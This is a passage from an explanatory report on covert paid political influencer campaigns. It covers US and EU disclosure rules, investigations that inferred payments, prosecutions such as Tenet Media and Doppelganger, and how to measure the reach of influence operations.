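| Does the account show a false identity? | An invented name, biography or home town | Platform records, other profiles of the same person |
| Does a law require disclosure? | A duty on the poster, the sponsor or the publisher | The country, the office at stake and who received the money |

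A campaign is covert if it hides the payment or the sponsor. Scripts show how organised a campaign is, but open campaigns use them too. A covert campaign can be lawful and an open one unlawful, so whether a campaign broke the law is a separate question, and the answer determines which authority can act.

The case of a creator who called himself Drew shows why identity should be examined separately from payment. He complained on TikTok about grocery prices near Dallas, and one of his videos drew nearly 3 million views. He later admitted that it was all paid for and that he did not live in Texas. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified him as one of more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post. He was a real person, but he had lied about where he lived, which was the detail that made his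 complaint persuasive.

Knowing that AI wrote a post answers none of the five questions. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites a New York Times count of at least 304 TikTok accounts fronted by AI-generated people. Their identities are false, but that doesn't show whether a sponsor paid for them or somebody made them out of enthusiasm or for a share of the platform's revenue. Drew's videos, by contrast, showed a real person whose pay was hidden. An AI company's logs help only when they contain the instructions, and a client's brief would be equally good evidence if a human copywriter had carried it out.

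### What American law requires

Two federal agencies could plausibly regulate paid political posts, but neither requires the poster to disclose the payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires influencers to say when a brand has paid them, but a spokesperson told CNN (2024) that its rules cover only content related to "commerce". The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires "paid for by" notices on television spots and mailers. When it extended its rules to internet advertising, it included payments to websites, apps and advertising platforms but left out payments to individuals.

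According to The Nightly's *The new dark money*, a campaign must disclose that it paid a social media company to show an influencer's video to more people. But no federal rule requires the influencer to disclose that the campaign paid for the video itself.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, found that only four states have disclosure rules for influencers, and that these cover state and local races but not elections to Congress. California's rules reveal the most, because the state also makes campaigns report payments to subcontractors. This let reporters trace money from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor through three companies to Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, who received $21,500.

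Even there, disclosures were often missing or hard to find. The Times found no disclosure on three TikTok posts for another candidate, Katie Porter, by influencers her campaign had paid. On seven others, viewers could see the disclosure only by opening a section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive. Porter said everything had gone through review and complied with the law. One of her influencers said he and the campaign had agreed to put the notice in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. TikTok's ban thus gives creators a reason to hide the disclosures that California requires. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission investigated undisclosed posts for Steyer and closed the case without fines.

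For federal races, an investigator has to rely on campaign filings, which can be uninformative or wrong. One congressional candidate in New York listed a $300 payment to Greene as "staff salary", though he said Greene was never an employee. Campaigns can also pay creators through agencies. AlterNet's *It's a racket* quotes the Times' finding that much of the money comes from nonprofit advocacy groups that don't have to report their spending. Finding no payment in the FEC's database is therefore weak evidence that nobody paid.

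U.S. federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections and requires agents of foreign governments to register. Prosecutors have used these laws to bring cases against foreign-funded operations even where the posts themselves were lawful.

### What European law requires

The European Union regulates political advertising according to the purpose of the message rather than the company that carries it. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 2025 and covers messages, normally paid for, that serve a political actor or aim to influence a vote or legislation. Each message must carry a label that names the sponsor and leads to a notice with details such as the amount paid. In the three months before an election, providers may not sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU. The regulation does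 not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

An influencer in Kraków who takes money to praise a parliamentary candidate is taking part in political advertising that needs a label. An influencer in Kansas can do the same for a congressional candidate without breaking any federal disclosure rule. The European definition of political advertising also covers campaigns about laws, such as one on chip exports, which American election rules mostly don't cover.

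The gap in Europe is in enforcement, because platforms can see a video but not the payment behind it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, requires the largest ones to keep public libraries of advertisements, but undeclared paid posts will not appear there. The Integrity Institute's *Defining Online Paid Content* cites a 2023 estimate by Democracy Reporting International that influencers properly disclose as little as 30–35% of their paid political content. Any such estimate is uncertain, since nobody can count secret payments.

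*Undue Influence(rs)* (2025), a paper by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, calls on platforms to do more under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, which may make hiring creators more attractive because it is one of the remaining ways to buy attention on their services.

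### The market for undisclosed posts

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, has charted how money, power and access move among political actors, governments, intermediaries, creators, platforms and audiences (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*). The intermediaries matter most to an investigator. Talent agencies, marketing firms and partnership platforms stand between client and creator for ordinary business reasons, but they hide the client as effectively as a front company would. Linzer and colleagues note that clients can hire groups of influencers to make a topic look popular, which closely resembles what platforms remove as coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

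Agencies that supply many small creators most resemble the Moldovan model. The Times found at least 87 people registered with one of them, SideShift, who had posted for Steyer or for a Senate candidate in Michigan, or had joined a campaign to post clips of a Senate candidate in Texas. Most of the posts did not mention money. One woman promoted Steyer in California, then complained on another account about the cost of living "here in Michigan", and then discussed affordability in Wisconsin on a third. She was in Missouri, according to corporate records. SideShift said it advises creators to follow disclosure requirements and wants clearer laws. Unlike InfoLider, the company operates openly, and reporters could read its records.

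Prices vary widely. Steyer's campaign paid one influencer with over 14 million TikTok followers $400,000 in total, and Porter's paid $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post. Drew's employer offered up to $30, more than ten times what a post cost in Moldova. The Philippines has a similar trade. *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025) found high demand for influencers in its 2022 elections and treated hiring them as a grey area of campaigning.

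In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily influencers would hide a payment. It invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video in support of a congressional candidate. The offer matched each influencer's politics and came with a condition: "we ask that you not disclose that the video is paid content". Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) gives the replies:

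- 21 were interested and did not object to the condition.
- 5 declined.
- 2 asked questions about it.

The headline figure of 35% in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) is 21 of the 60 influencers it approached. The title says they "agree" to the deal, which is too strong, because they had only expressed interest by email. In 12 later phone interviews, nine influencers or their representatives (15% of those approached) confirmed that they would hide the payment. Talent managers gave three of the nine confirmations, and one manager later disputed that the exchange amounted to acceptance. NewsGuard paid nobody and commissioned no videos.

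The 32 influencers outside those three groups may never have read the email, so the rate among people who considered the offer could be much higher than 35%. Even if the 60 had been a random sample of political influencers, the uncertainty range would be about 24% to 48%. The sting supports the modest conclusion that a sponsor who asks a few dozen influencers to conceal a payment will find several who are willing. Because NewsGuard tailored the candidate to the influencer, the sting tested whether influencers would hide payment for promoting a view they probably already held, not whether they would promote a new one for money.

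One conservative influencer from Missouri challenged the callers, cited her state's disclosure requirements and later posted a recording. She may have been wrong about the law, since state rules of this kind don't cover congressional races, but she was right that TikTok forbids such deals.

### Inferring payment from a link

NewsGuard knew its terms because it had written them. In a November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, a publication of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, Philip Dowdell looked at more than 80 X influencers who promoted AI-industry articles and had to infer payment from the outside. His inference has three steps.

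1. **The posts share a route.** A short link in the post passed through an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign, before the reader reached the article. Dowdell found over 8,000 such posts, most of them unrelated to AI.
2. **The route belongs to one company.** In 2022 WIRED had identified a web address used by Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, and links to that address already passed through mycreator.studio. Many of the links also ended in tags that named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.
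3. **The company pays for results.** An archived copy of its web application from December 2023 contained terms under which creators earn fees for tracked "conversions", such as clicks or donations. One influencer who had shared over 100 of the links also invited followers to sign up and become paid influencers.

The evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns is strong, but the evidence that each person earned money is weaker, since the terms predate the AI campaigns and a creator whose link nobody followed might have received nothing. The links also don't identify the client. One post, disclosed as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and two technology investors, but this does not show who paid for the posts that favoured Nvidia. Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites whose articles the influencers promoted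 did not respond.

Dowdell qualified the claim of payment with "likely". The headline of a later article, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026), stated the payment as fact, though the summary beneath it said "reportedly".

Another investigation on the same site shows why similar messages must be judged separately. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparent fake personas, posing as day traders or a nurse's aide, that also took Nvidia's side on chip exports. X listed about 80% of them as American but warned for nearly all of those that the location might be wrong. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and could not identify their source. The influencers are real people who were probably paid. The personas have false identities and an unknown client, and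 taking the same side as the influencers does not show that they share a sponsor.

Inferring payment from weaker evidence can harm innocent people. On 29 November 2026 an X account published a list of 157 influencers it accused of being on the Democratic National Committee's payroll. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that another account had posted the same image and nearly the same words in March 2025. The spreadsheet listed audience figures but no payments, and many of its names matched the public roster of one talent agency. The committee had paid a company in the agency's group $210,000 for advertising in 2022, but nothing connected the money to the people on the list. A real payment to an agency and a real list of its clients can look like proof when shown together, but an investigator needs evidence linking them, such as a contract, an invoice or a creator's own statement.

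### Four hard cases

The table gives the usual answers for four cases. The last column covers US federal law, and its answers for the influencer and the paid believer would be different under the EU's regulation.

| Case | Payment hidden | Sponsor hidden | Message dictated | Identity false | Federal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer silently paid to back a congressional candidate | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
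| Volunteers who post a union's script | No payment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commentators with undisclosed government roles | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Possibly |
| Person paid to post AI-written political text that she believes | Only if she stays silent | Only if she stays silent | Yes | No | No |

The influencer Greene attacked Senator Ed Markey's opponent in two videos without mentioning any payment, and FEC filings showed none. A spokesperson for Commonwealth Together, a political committee that supports Markey, told the Times that it had paid Greene $3,500 through his agency. Greene said he took the money because he thought Markey was the more progressive candidate. The payment was covert and apparently lawful. One such deal is hardly an operation, but arranging dozens and telling creators to conceal them would fit the definition.

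An instruction not to disclose a sponsor is a different kind of evidence from a missing disclosure. An agency emailed a TikTok creator in Michigan that "disclosure is not required" and that the sponsor, the advocacy group Majority Forward, would not appear in her content. Majority Forward said the email explained the FEC's rules and that it had followed them. Even if that is true, such an email shows that the sponsor planned for viewers not to know, so an investigator should keep it.

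A union that openly asks members to post its text is not running a covert operation, even if a chatbot wrote every word. The campaign becomes covert if the union tells members to deny their membership, or if a hidden client funds it without their knowledge. From outside, these cases can look alike. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict chip sales to China. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that seven accounts made the same claim about the bill "stripping" President Trump of power. Johnston (2026) asked in the headline of *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* whether somebody was paying them. Matching phrases are a good reason to ask that, but they don't prove payment.

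**Government commentators.** Cushing (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had given government roles to several conservative veterans with large online followings, who defended the defence secretary and attacked his critics. Neither the Pentagon nor the men disclosed the roles, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them. The men used their own accounts, but the hidden sponsor is enough to make the arrangement covert. American law may also apply, since Congress forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda. In 2005 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Education Department had broken that ban by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams without disclosure.

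Contact with a government proves much less. Columbia Journalism Review compiled a list of 189 influencers with ties to the administration of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, using criteria that included attendance at a press briefing and how often they posted about the administration. One would also expect unpaid supporters to attend briefings and post often, so only a contract or a payment would move someone from this list into the Pentagon's row.

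Suppose a woman takes $30 to post a paragraph that a campaign produced with ChatGPT, and she agrees with all of it. Her sincerity matters for judging her, and it makes "bot" or "troll" the wrong word. But her readers still don't know that a sponsor chose the subject and the day, or whether she would have stayed silent without the money. Sponsors can also pay for silence on other subjects. Current Affairs' *How Top "Progressive" Influencers Compromised Their Independence* describes a contract with Chorus, a programme that funds left-leaning creators. The contract barred creators from criticising other participants and required secrecy. If the woman writes "paid for by the campaign" above the paragraph, she discloses both the payment and the sponsor, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

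### Should every paid post carry a label?

Some critics see the concealment itself as the harm, whoever pays. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2025) argued that people can't make informed decisions if they can't tell public sentiment from manufactured opinion, and it called on the FEC and Congress to require disclosure. Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose it. In a July survey by the Rainey Center, 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers at all, even with disclosure.

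Opponents worry about government interference in political speech. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, called regulating influencers impractical and pointed out that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. Linzer and colleagues, who want regulators to act, raise a less partisan worry about mistakes. They warn that closer scrutiny by platforms could lead to the removal of innocent, uncoordinated posts, and that commenters already accuse unpaid creators of taking money, a false accusation that the 157 people on the spreadsheet also faced.

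Much of the dispute is about what should trigger the duty to disclose. A rule based on payment for a particular post would not cover the union's volunteers, and it would be easy for the person paid to follow because they know they were paid. A rule based on coordination or "ties" with a political actor would cover activists, guests at press briefings and anyone who shares a party's talking points. The evidence favours the narrower rule, with the main duty on the sponsor. In Porter's case, for example, one creator's agency said nobody had given it instructions about disclosure, and the creator's post included no disclosure.

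A narrow rule would make lawful promoters easier to recognise, and an unlabelled paid post would be a violation in itself, without anyone having to prove foreign involvement. A hostile state would ignore the rule. Its weak point is tracing the money. Takano concedes that campaigns can hide payments under layers of vendors, and his bill refers to money from candidates and political committees, while much of the market is funded by nonprofit groups that do not have to report the money.

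## Tracing the money and proving who gave the orders

AI companies and journalists can publish an attribution qualified with "likely", as OpenAI and Model Republic do, but a prosecutor has to show that a specific person committed a specific illegal act. Five cases made public since 2024 show how far governments have got in proving this. Four involve Russia or money from Russia. In the fifth, Romanian prosecutors are still investigating who paid TikTok users to support a presidential candidate.

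### What a court needs

A threat report can attribute an operation to "a user in Russia" and stop there. To convict someone over hired posting, a court needs four things that the report can leave out:

- **An identified person.** An account, a company or a country is not enough.
- **A payment** that connects the organiser to whoever published the content.
- **Knowledge.** The accused must have known the facts that made the conduct illegal, such as where the money came from.
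- **A breached law.** Hiding the sponsor of a political opinion is rarely a crime in itself, so prosecutors use laws on foreign agents, sanctions, trademarks, bribery or party finance.

Court documents also differ in how much they prove. To get a seizure warrant, an American investigator needs to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief, and nobody argues the other side. An indictment is an accusation a grand jury has approved after hearing only from prosecutors. A conviction means that the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt even after the defence challenged it.

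| Source of proof | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | Who paid whom, when and how much | The payer may be a shell company and the stated purpose false |
| Cryptocurrency records | The path between wallets, and a name if the path reaches an exchange that checks identity | The named person may be a middleman |
| Server and login records | That one person or team controlled several accounts | Which member of the team was typing |
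| Chat logs and emails | Orders, and what people knew | The writers may use invented names |
| Contracts and invoices | Prices, terms and sometimes the exact text that somebody paid for | The client on the contract may be a front |
| Seized internal documents | Plans, targets and lines of command | A proposal doesn't prove that anyone carried it out |
| Insiders | Who knew what, and what coded messages meant | They may be protecting themselves |
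| Leaks and hacked files | The same as seized documents | A court has to know that nobody altered them |

### The money behind Tenet Media

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, with conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). FARA requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Attorney General. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024), RT secretly funded and directed a video company in Tennessee. Courthouse News identified it as Tenet Media and its founders as Lauren Chen and her husband, Liam Donovan. Under FARA, prosecutors had to show only that the people behind the company willfully failed to register, not that any video was false.

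Between October 2023 and August 2024, Tenet received roughly $9.7 million in about 30 wire transfers, nearly 90% of all deposits into its account. The money came from seven companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, none of which was the British company that had signed the contract. A note on one Turkish transfer of $318,800 described it as payment for iPhones, but Tenet had invoiced for staff costs and commentators' fees. The mismatch is good evidence that somebody was hiding the money's purpose. Every transfer passed through a bank in Manhattan, so prosecutors in New York could bring the case.

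About $8.7 million went to the production companies of three commentators. One earned $400,000 a month for four videos a week, or about $23,000 a video, and another earned $100,000 a video. One of the founders had warned the sponsor in February 2023 that advertising was very unlikely to cover such fees. The sponsor approved them anyway, which an ordinary investor probably would not have done.

The supposed investor was a banker called "Eduard Grigoriann". Prosecutors say he did not exist, and that one person ran his email account and those of his three assistants. On about 39 occasions, somebody opened his account and an assistant's from the same internet address at around the same time. The assistant also misspelled his surname in at least four emails. "Grigoriann" joined a video call scheduled for 5 p.m. Paris time an hour early, at 4:58 p.m. Moscow time, and then searched Google for the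 time in Paris.

Afanasyeva worked inside the company as "Helena Shudra". Somebody used that account about 173 times from a Moscow IP address, the same one used for her personal Gmail. The account was also registered to an email name made up of parts of her name and her birth year, which ties it to her more closely than an IP address that colleagues in one office could share. In the first half of 2024 she sent Tenet's staff about 841 video clips, which they routinely posted. After the terrorist attack on a Moscow music venue in March, she asked for a commentator to focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", although ISIS had claimed responsibility. One commentator agreed to cover it.

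Prosecutors allege that the founders knew their investors were Russian and that two of the commentators did not. The founders had previously worked for RT and privately called both RT and their new investors "the Russians". One founder searched for the time in Moscow while waiting for a late payment. One of the two commentators insisted on information about Grigoriann before signing and received an invented one-page profile. His only recorded complaint was that it mentioned "social justice". No court has tested the prosecutors' account.

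The indictment charges only the two RT employees and contains no evidence of AI-generated content. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, last updated in February 2025, lists both as at large. They face up to 5 years in prison on the FARA charge and up to 20 on the money laundering charge.

### Doppelganger's files

In the same month, the FBI applied for a warrant to seize 32 web domains belonging to Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitates news websites. The case is called United States of America v. Certain Domains because the action is against property rather than a person. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent gives two legal grounds: money laundering to promote sanctions violations and, for the sites that copied American newspapers and broadcasters,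 trademark counterfeiting.

The evidence on who gave the orders is unusually good. Ilya Gambashidze runs the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that did much of the work. He took notes on at least 20 meetings linked to Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In the notes, someone called "SVK" approves some ideas and rejects others. From the initials, the context and the person's supervisory role, the agent concluded that SVK was Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff.

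The agency's invoices connect spending to published articles. The FBI obtained at least 27 invoices for translation work, including one dated 18 December 2023 that listed six files whose names matched headlines on the imitation Washington Post and Fox News sites. An invoice like this can show that the agency paid for a particular text, which is much harder to explain away than a general contract for "media services".

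The cryptocurrency trail had a less useful end. Investigators followed it in four steps:

1. Companies that sell web domains handed over records of payments from accounts in invented names.
2. Analysis software grouped the wallets that had made the payments into a cluster.
3. The money in the cluster came from one account at a cryptocurrency exchange.
4. The exchange held Russian identity documents for the account's owner, whom the affidavit calls "Konstantin".

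When American investigators interviewed Konstantin in March 2024, he said he moved money for people he did not know. The money trail supported the claim that the funds came from abroad, which the laundering law requires, but it did not identify a client. The law requires only that somebody sent the money into the United States to promote a crime, not that the money came from one, so even tiny payments can count. In June 2024 one of the invented customers paid $10.48 to renew two domains.

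To show that Gambashidze knew about the sanctions against him, agents spoke to a relative who is an American citizen. The relative confirmed that Gambashidze knew and reported his reply that "what they say about me is not completely true". This was more direct evidence of his knowledge than a login record could provide.

The affidavit also contains the strongest official evidence of AI production in any of the five cases. OpenAI's records showed that the operation had bought several accounts and used them to write and edit articles and comments for its websites. Investigators linked five email addresses to these accounts. One shared browser cookies with the Gmail address of Reliable Recent News, one of the operation's brands, so the same device had probably opened both. Another shared cookies with 37 more addresses, almost all named after the operation's sites. Meta's records also showed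 advertisements about American politicians with apparently AI-generated images and videos.

Evidence of paid amplifiers is much weaker. The agent lists the use of "influencers" among the operation's methods, and one meeting note reads "we need influencers! A lot of them and everywhere", but the affidavit traces no payment to any of them. The agency kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, including politicians, journalists and comedians, which the agent describes as a list of people the agency monitored. Another plan, for 200 accounts on X, four in each American state, relied on fictitious local activists.

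### The Insider's hacked correspondence

Two years later, *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), published by The Insider in October, used hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and the same agency to describe the agency's staff and methods. The investigation found a team of hundreds, including Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the ministry's university, who invented stories in several languages and passed them off as Western journalism. Designers made deepfakes, and political strategists used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues. That use of AI would leave no trace in the wording of a post.

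The agency reported to its client, the Presidential Administration, by keeping a folder of its own press coverage, which included reposts of its stories, attempts to debunk them, and reports on the Stars of David that Russian agents painted on buildings in Paris in 2023. The FBI's documents show the same practice, which makes the hacked files more credible. One of the FBI's documents summarises 15 publications about the operation as proof that Western countries were "seriously concerned".

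However, a press folder is weak evidence that the agency was responsible for every story in it. An agency that wants its contract renewed has a reason to take credit for other people's work, as the "Dark Clark" operators did. One story in the folder, a false claim that Ukraine's president owned yachts, had also appeared on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by a former US Marine who lives in Russia. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

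The staff are paid, but they work inside the organisation and hide behind invented bylines and copied newspapers. They are more like a troll farm's hired staff than people who sell posts from their own accounts.

### The bot farm of July 2024

Two months before the Doppelganger seizure, American authorities acted against an operation that used AI but did not depend on paid people to spread its messages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two domains. RT had developed the software, and Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) operated it. The operators used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, and posted through their profiles. X suspended the remaining accounts.

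The investigators could concentrate on the system and the accounts because there were no recruits to interview, no wages to trace and nobody whose knowledge of the operation was in doubt. The search and the seizure also required only probable cause, so it is hard to judge from this case how the evidence would have fared at a trial.

### Payments to TikTok users in Romania

Romanian investigators, by contrast, have evidence of real people and traceable payments. Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December. According to records released by the country's Supreme Council of National Defence and quoted in Protos' *Romania seizes $7M from crypto entrepreneur linked to Călin Georgescu*, a cryptocurrency trader named Bogdan Peschir paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November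 to TikTok users who were promoting Georgescu. Some of the money was paid after the campaign had ended.

TikTok confirmed the sum, according to Radio Moldova's *Romanian politician accused of illicit TikTok campaign*. Prosecutors suspect Peschir of spending a larger amount, €1 million, on the campaign. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, puts his total TikTok donations from an account called "bogpr" at more than €1 million. Using the larger figure for payments to Georgescu's promoters would overstate the amount TikTok confirmed by nearly three times.

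Peschir says that his donations were voluntary and not tied to any agreement. This is the main weakness in the case, because TikTok users routinely send money to creators they like, and a transfer to someone who supports Georgescu does not by itself show payment for a post. Messages agreed before publication would be strong evidence of a deal, as would a pattern of creators receiving money after posts about Georgescu but not after their other posts.

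Other parts of the campaign look more clearly commercial. VSquare reports that FA Agency, a South African firm, offered creators up to $1,000 a video, and that creators followed scripts and coordinated their posting times. VSquare later reported that Romanian intelligence services had also described both fake accounts that boosted the candidate and real activists whom organisers coordinated on Telegram and Discord. DFRLab saw a resemblance to the Moldovan network, since Telegram groups in both countries taught people to edit supplied content so that it looked personal. An investigator would still have to show that Peschir's money paid for any of this.

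The published evidence concerns scripts and payments, not AI-generated content, and does not settle whether the creators knew of any sponsor beyond the agency or the "bogpr" account. Prosecutors are investigating voter bribery, money laundering and computer fraud, among other offences. They detained Peschir in March 2025, and Romania Insider's *Romanian court keeps under preventive arrest financier of pro-Russian politician Georgescu* (2025) reported in April that he had lost an appeal against his detention. That ruling did not decide his guilt. Bloomberg still asked whether he had really swayed the election in the original headline of a February 2026 feature, translated as Weinglass (2026), *A Romanian Presidential Election Intervened by Crypto Traders*.

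Georgescu faces two separate cases, neither of which depends on payments to TikTok users. Marica reported in *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial for complicity in attempted coup* that prosecutors had charged him with complicity in an attempted coup, alongside the alleged paramilitary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. The second case concerns alleged fascist and racist propaganda. Ernst (2026) reported in *Former Romanian presidential candidate on trial for far-right propaganda* that only the propaganda case had been cleared for public hearings by February 2026.

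### The conviction of Evghenia Gutul

The only conviction among the five cases is in Moldova and concerns party finance. Evghenia Gutul was governor of Gagauzia, an autonomous region, and had earlier been a secretary in the party of Ilan Shor, the oligarch linked to the paid posting network. Moldpres' *Prosecutor's Office provides details on governor's case* sets out the charge that between 2019 and 2022 she helped bring large sums into the country from an organised criminal group, mostly from Russia, by air and road. The party used the money for its own work and for political actions, including protests.

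On 5 August 2025 a court in Chișinău sentenced Gutul to seven years in prison and ordered the confiscation of about 40.9 million lei ($2.3 million at the rate used for the Moldovan wages). It sentenced a second party secretary, Svetlana Popan, to six years and ordered her to repay almost 9.7 million lei. Investigators had also seized two mobile phones and found 5.8 million lei in cash. These three sums add up to the 56.4 million lei that prosecutors gave as the total damage. Both women denied the charges. The court found that Gutul had acted knowingly, which is so far only an allegation in the American documents.

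The Court of Appeal upheld both sentences in May 2026. The decision took effect at once, although the defence had two months to appeal to the Supreme Court (Moldpres, *Moldovan Court of Appeal upholds sentence in file of Gagauzia's governor*). Gutul also lost her post automatically (Moldova Live, *Gagauzia is left without a Bashkan following the final conviction*). On 3 November, PRO TV Chișinău's *În pragul alegerilor din UTA Găgăuzia, Dodon îi solicită Maiei Sandu grațierea* (2026) reported that the Socialist leader Igor Dodon had asked President Sandu to pardon her and that the presidency had not yet replied. The Kremlin's spokesman called her prosecution politically motivated.

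The court did not decide whether anyone paid people to post, and AI content was not part of the case as prosecutors described it. The evidence for the paid posting network comes from reporters and researchers. The case is easy to mistake for proof of the network because DFRLab found 459 posts by the network that mentioned Gutul, with peaks when she appeared in court and after her sentence. DFRLab also describes the conviction as being about Russian funds in her 2023 campaign, whereas the prosecutors' account covers earlier years and the party's finances.

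### No court has yet proved both halves

No court record yet proves, for a single operation, that the organisers used AI to produce content and paid people to spread it.

| Case | Stage | Paid amplifiers | Did they know who paid? | AI in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet Media | Indictment, defendants at large | Yes, allegedly | The founders did and two commentators did not, allegedly | No |
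| Doppelganger | Seizure warrant | Planned, no payment traced | Not established | Yes, from OpenAI and Meta records |
| Bot farm | Search and seizure | No, fictitious profiles | Does not apply | Yes |
| Romania | Criminal investigation | Payments confirmed, agreement disputed | Not established | No |
| Gutul | Conviction, upheld on appeal | No, party finance | She knew where the party's money came from | No |

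Doppelganger comes closest because the same set of files covers AI accounts and plans for influencers. To connect the two, investigators would have to follow one post from the AI company's logs to the account that published it, then to the payment its owner received and the order behind it. In Moldova, they could start with the chatbot that collected the recruits' links. Seizing its database would give them a list of posts with the real names of the people who claimed money for them. They could then ask AI companies whether their models had written the text supplied to recruits.

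Such a search would fail if the operators had used an open-weight model, unless investigators also seized the computer it ran on. Prosecutors in these cases don't have to prove that the operators used AI, because none of the charges depends on how the content was written. Investigators therefore have little reason to spend time on it.

### Why the recruits and the organisers rarely stand trial

Unwitting participants lack the knowledge that most of these offences require. FARA punishes a willful failure to register, and conspiracy requires a knowing agreement. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but the Tenet commentator who kept asking about his investor did roughly the opposite. People like him are also more useful as witnesses than as defendants, because they can testify to what the organisers told them.

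Knowing the source of the money does not by itself lead to charges either. The founders of Tenet allegedly knew the money was Russian, and the indictment does not charge them. Many of the Moldovan recruits knew their pay came from Moscow, but a prosecutor would still need an offence that covers taking about $70 to post on TikTok, and would have to prove it separately for each of about 200 people while the organisers stayed abroad.

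The organisers are usually beyond the court's reach. American courts do not begin a criminal trial without the defendant, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. Even a conviction may change little, as Shor's career in Moscow shows. Police can arrest only those at home, such as Gutul, whom they detained at Chișinău airport, and Peschir in Romania.

Governments therefore act against what the organisers own or rent abroad. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Gambashidze and his agency, which made it illegal for American companies to serve them without a licence. Six months later the FBI used those sanctions to argue that renting a web address for a few dollars was part of a crime.

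## Measuring how far an operation reached and what it changed

A prosecutor can convict an organiser without showing that the posts changed anyone's mind, but platforms, election officials and journalists need to consider whether they did, because they have to decide how much attention an operation deserves. The first figure they see is usually a large estimate of reach. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone around the 2016 US election, and researchers still debate what effect that had.

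### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Output is what an operation publishes, and reach is the number of people who see it. Engagement by outsiders means likes, replies and shares from people the operation does not control. Effect is the change in what people believe or how they vote, compared with what would have happened without the operation.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What inflates it |
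|---|---|---|
| Output | Count posts, articles and accounts | Old posts submitted as new work; generated texts that nobody published |
| Reach | View counts, or failing that, follower counts | Bought views; repeat views; followers counted as readers |
| Engagement by outsiders | Likes, replies and shares, minus those from the operation's own accounts | Members who like one another's posts; replies the operation wrote to itself |
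| Change in belief or vote | Compare people who saw the content with similar people who did not | Credit for events that would have happened anyway |

Engagement is the easiest of the four to fake with paid people. Members of the Moldovan network had orders to like one another's posts, and DFRLab's totals for its 253 accounts work out to about 77 likes per post. If about three in ten members had liked each post, they would have supplied all of those likes.

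Operations that use AI can also write both sides of a conversation. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes how "Sneer Review" often generated a post and then the comments replying to it. The same operation generated criticism of a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, then wrote a long article claiming the game had met with a widespread backlash. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found four Telegram posts on four accounts, two of which quoted the other two. All four texts came from the same batch, although to a reader it looks like one channel taking an interest in another.

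An investigator should exclude engagement from the operation's known accounts before she counts the rest. The remaining count is an upper limit on engagement from outside the operation, since she has rarely found all of its accounts.

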